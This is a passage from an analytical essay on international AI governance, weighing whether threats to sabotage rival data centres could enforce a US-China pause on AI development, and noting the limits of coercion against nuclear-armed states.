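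Sabotage might stop a project when trade restrictions couldn't. Fudenberg and Koh note that two recent proposals would sustain cooperation between the United States and China through threats to disable or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat could be more credible than a threat to resume a dangerous race, because carrying it out would remove a danger instead of adding one. But attacking a nuclear-armed state could start a war, and a government might hesitate to risk that over an uncertain report of cheating.

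Coercion is therefore most useful against states that depend on the coalition for chips and can't retaliate. It could keep the number of racers small once the leading states had agreed. But MIRI's coalition can't start without the consent of the United States and China, the two states that would be hardest for outsiders to coerce.
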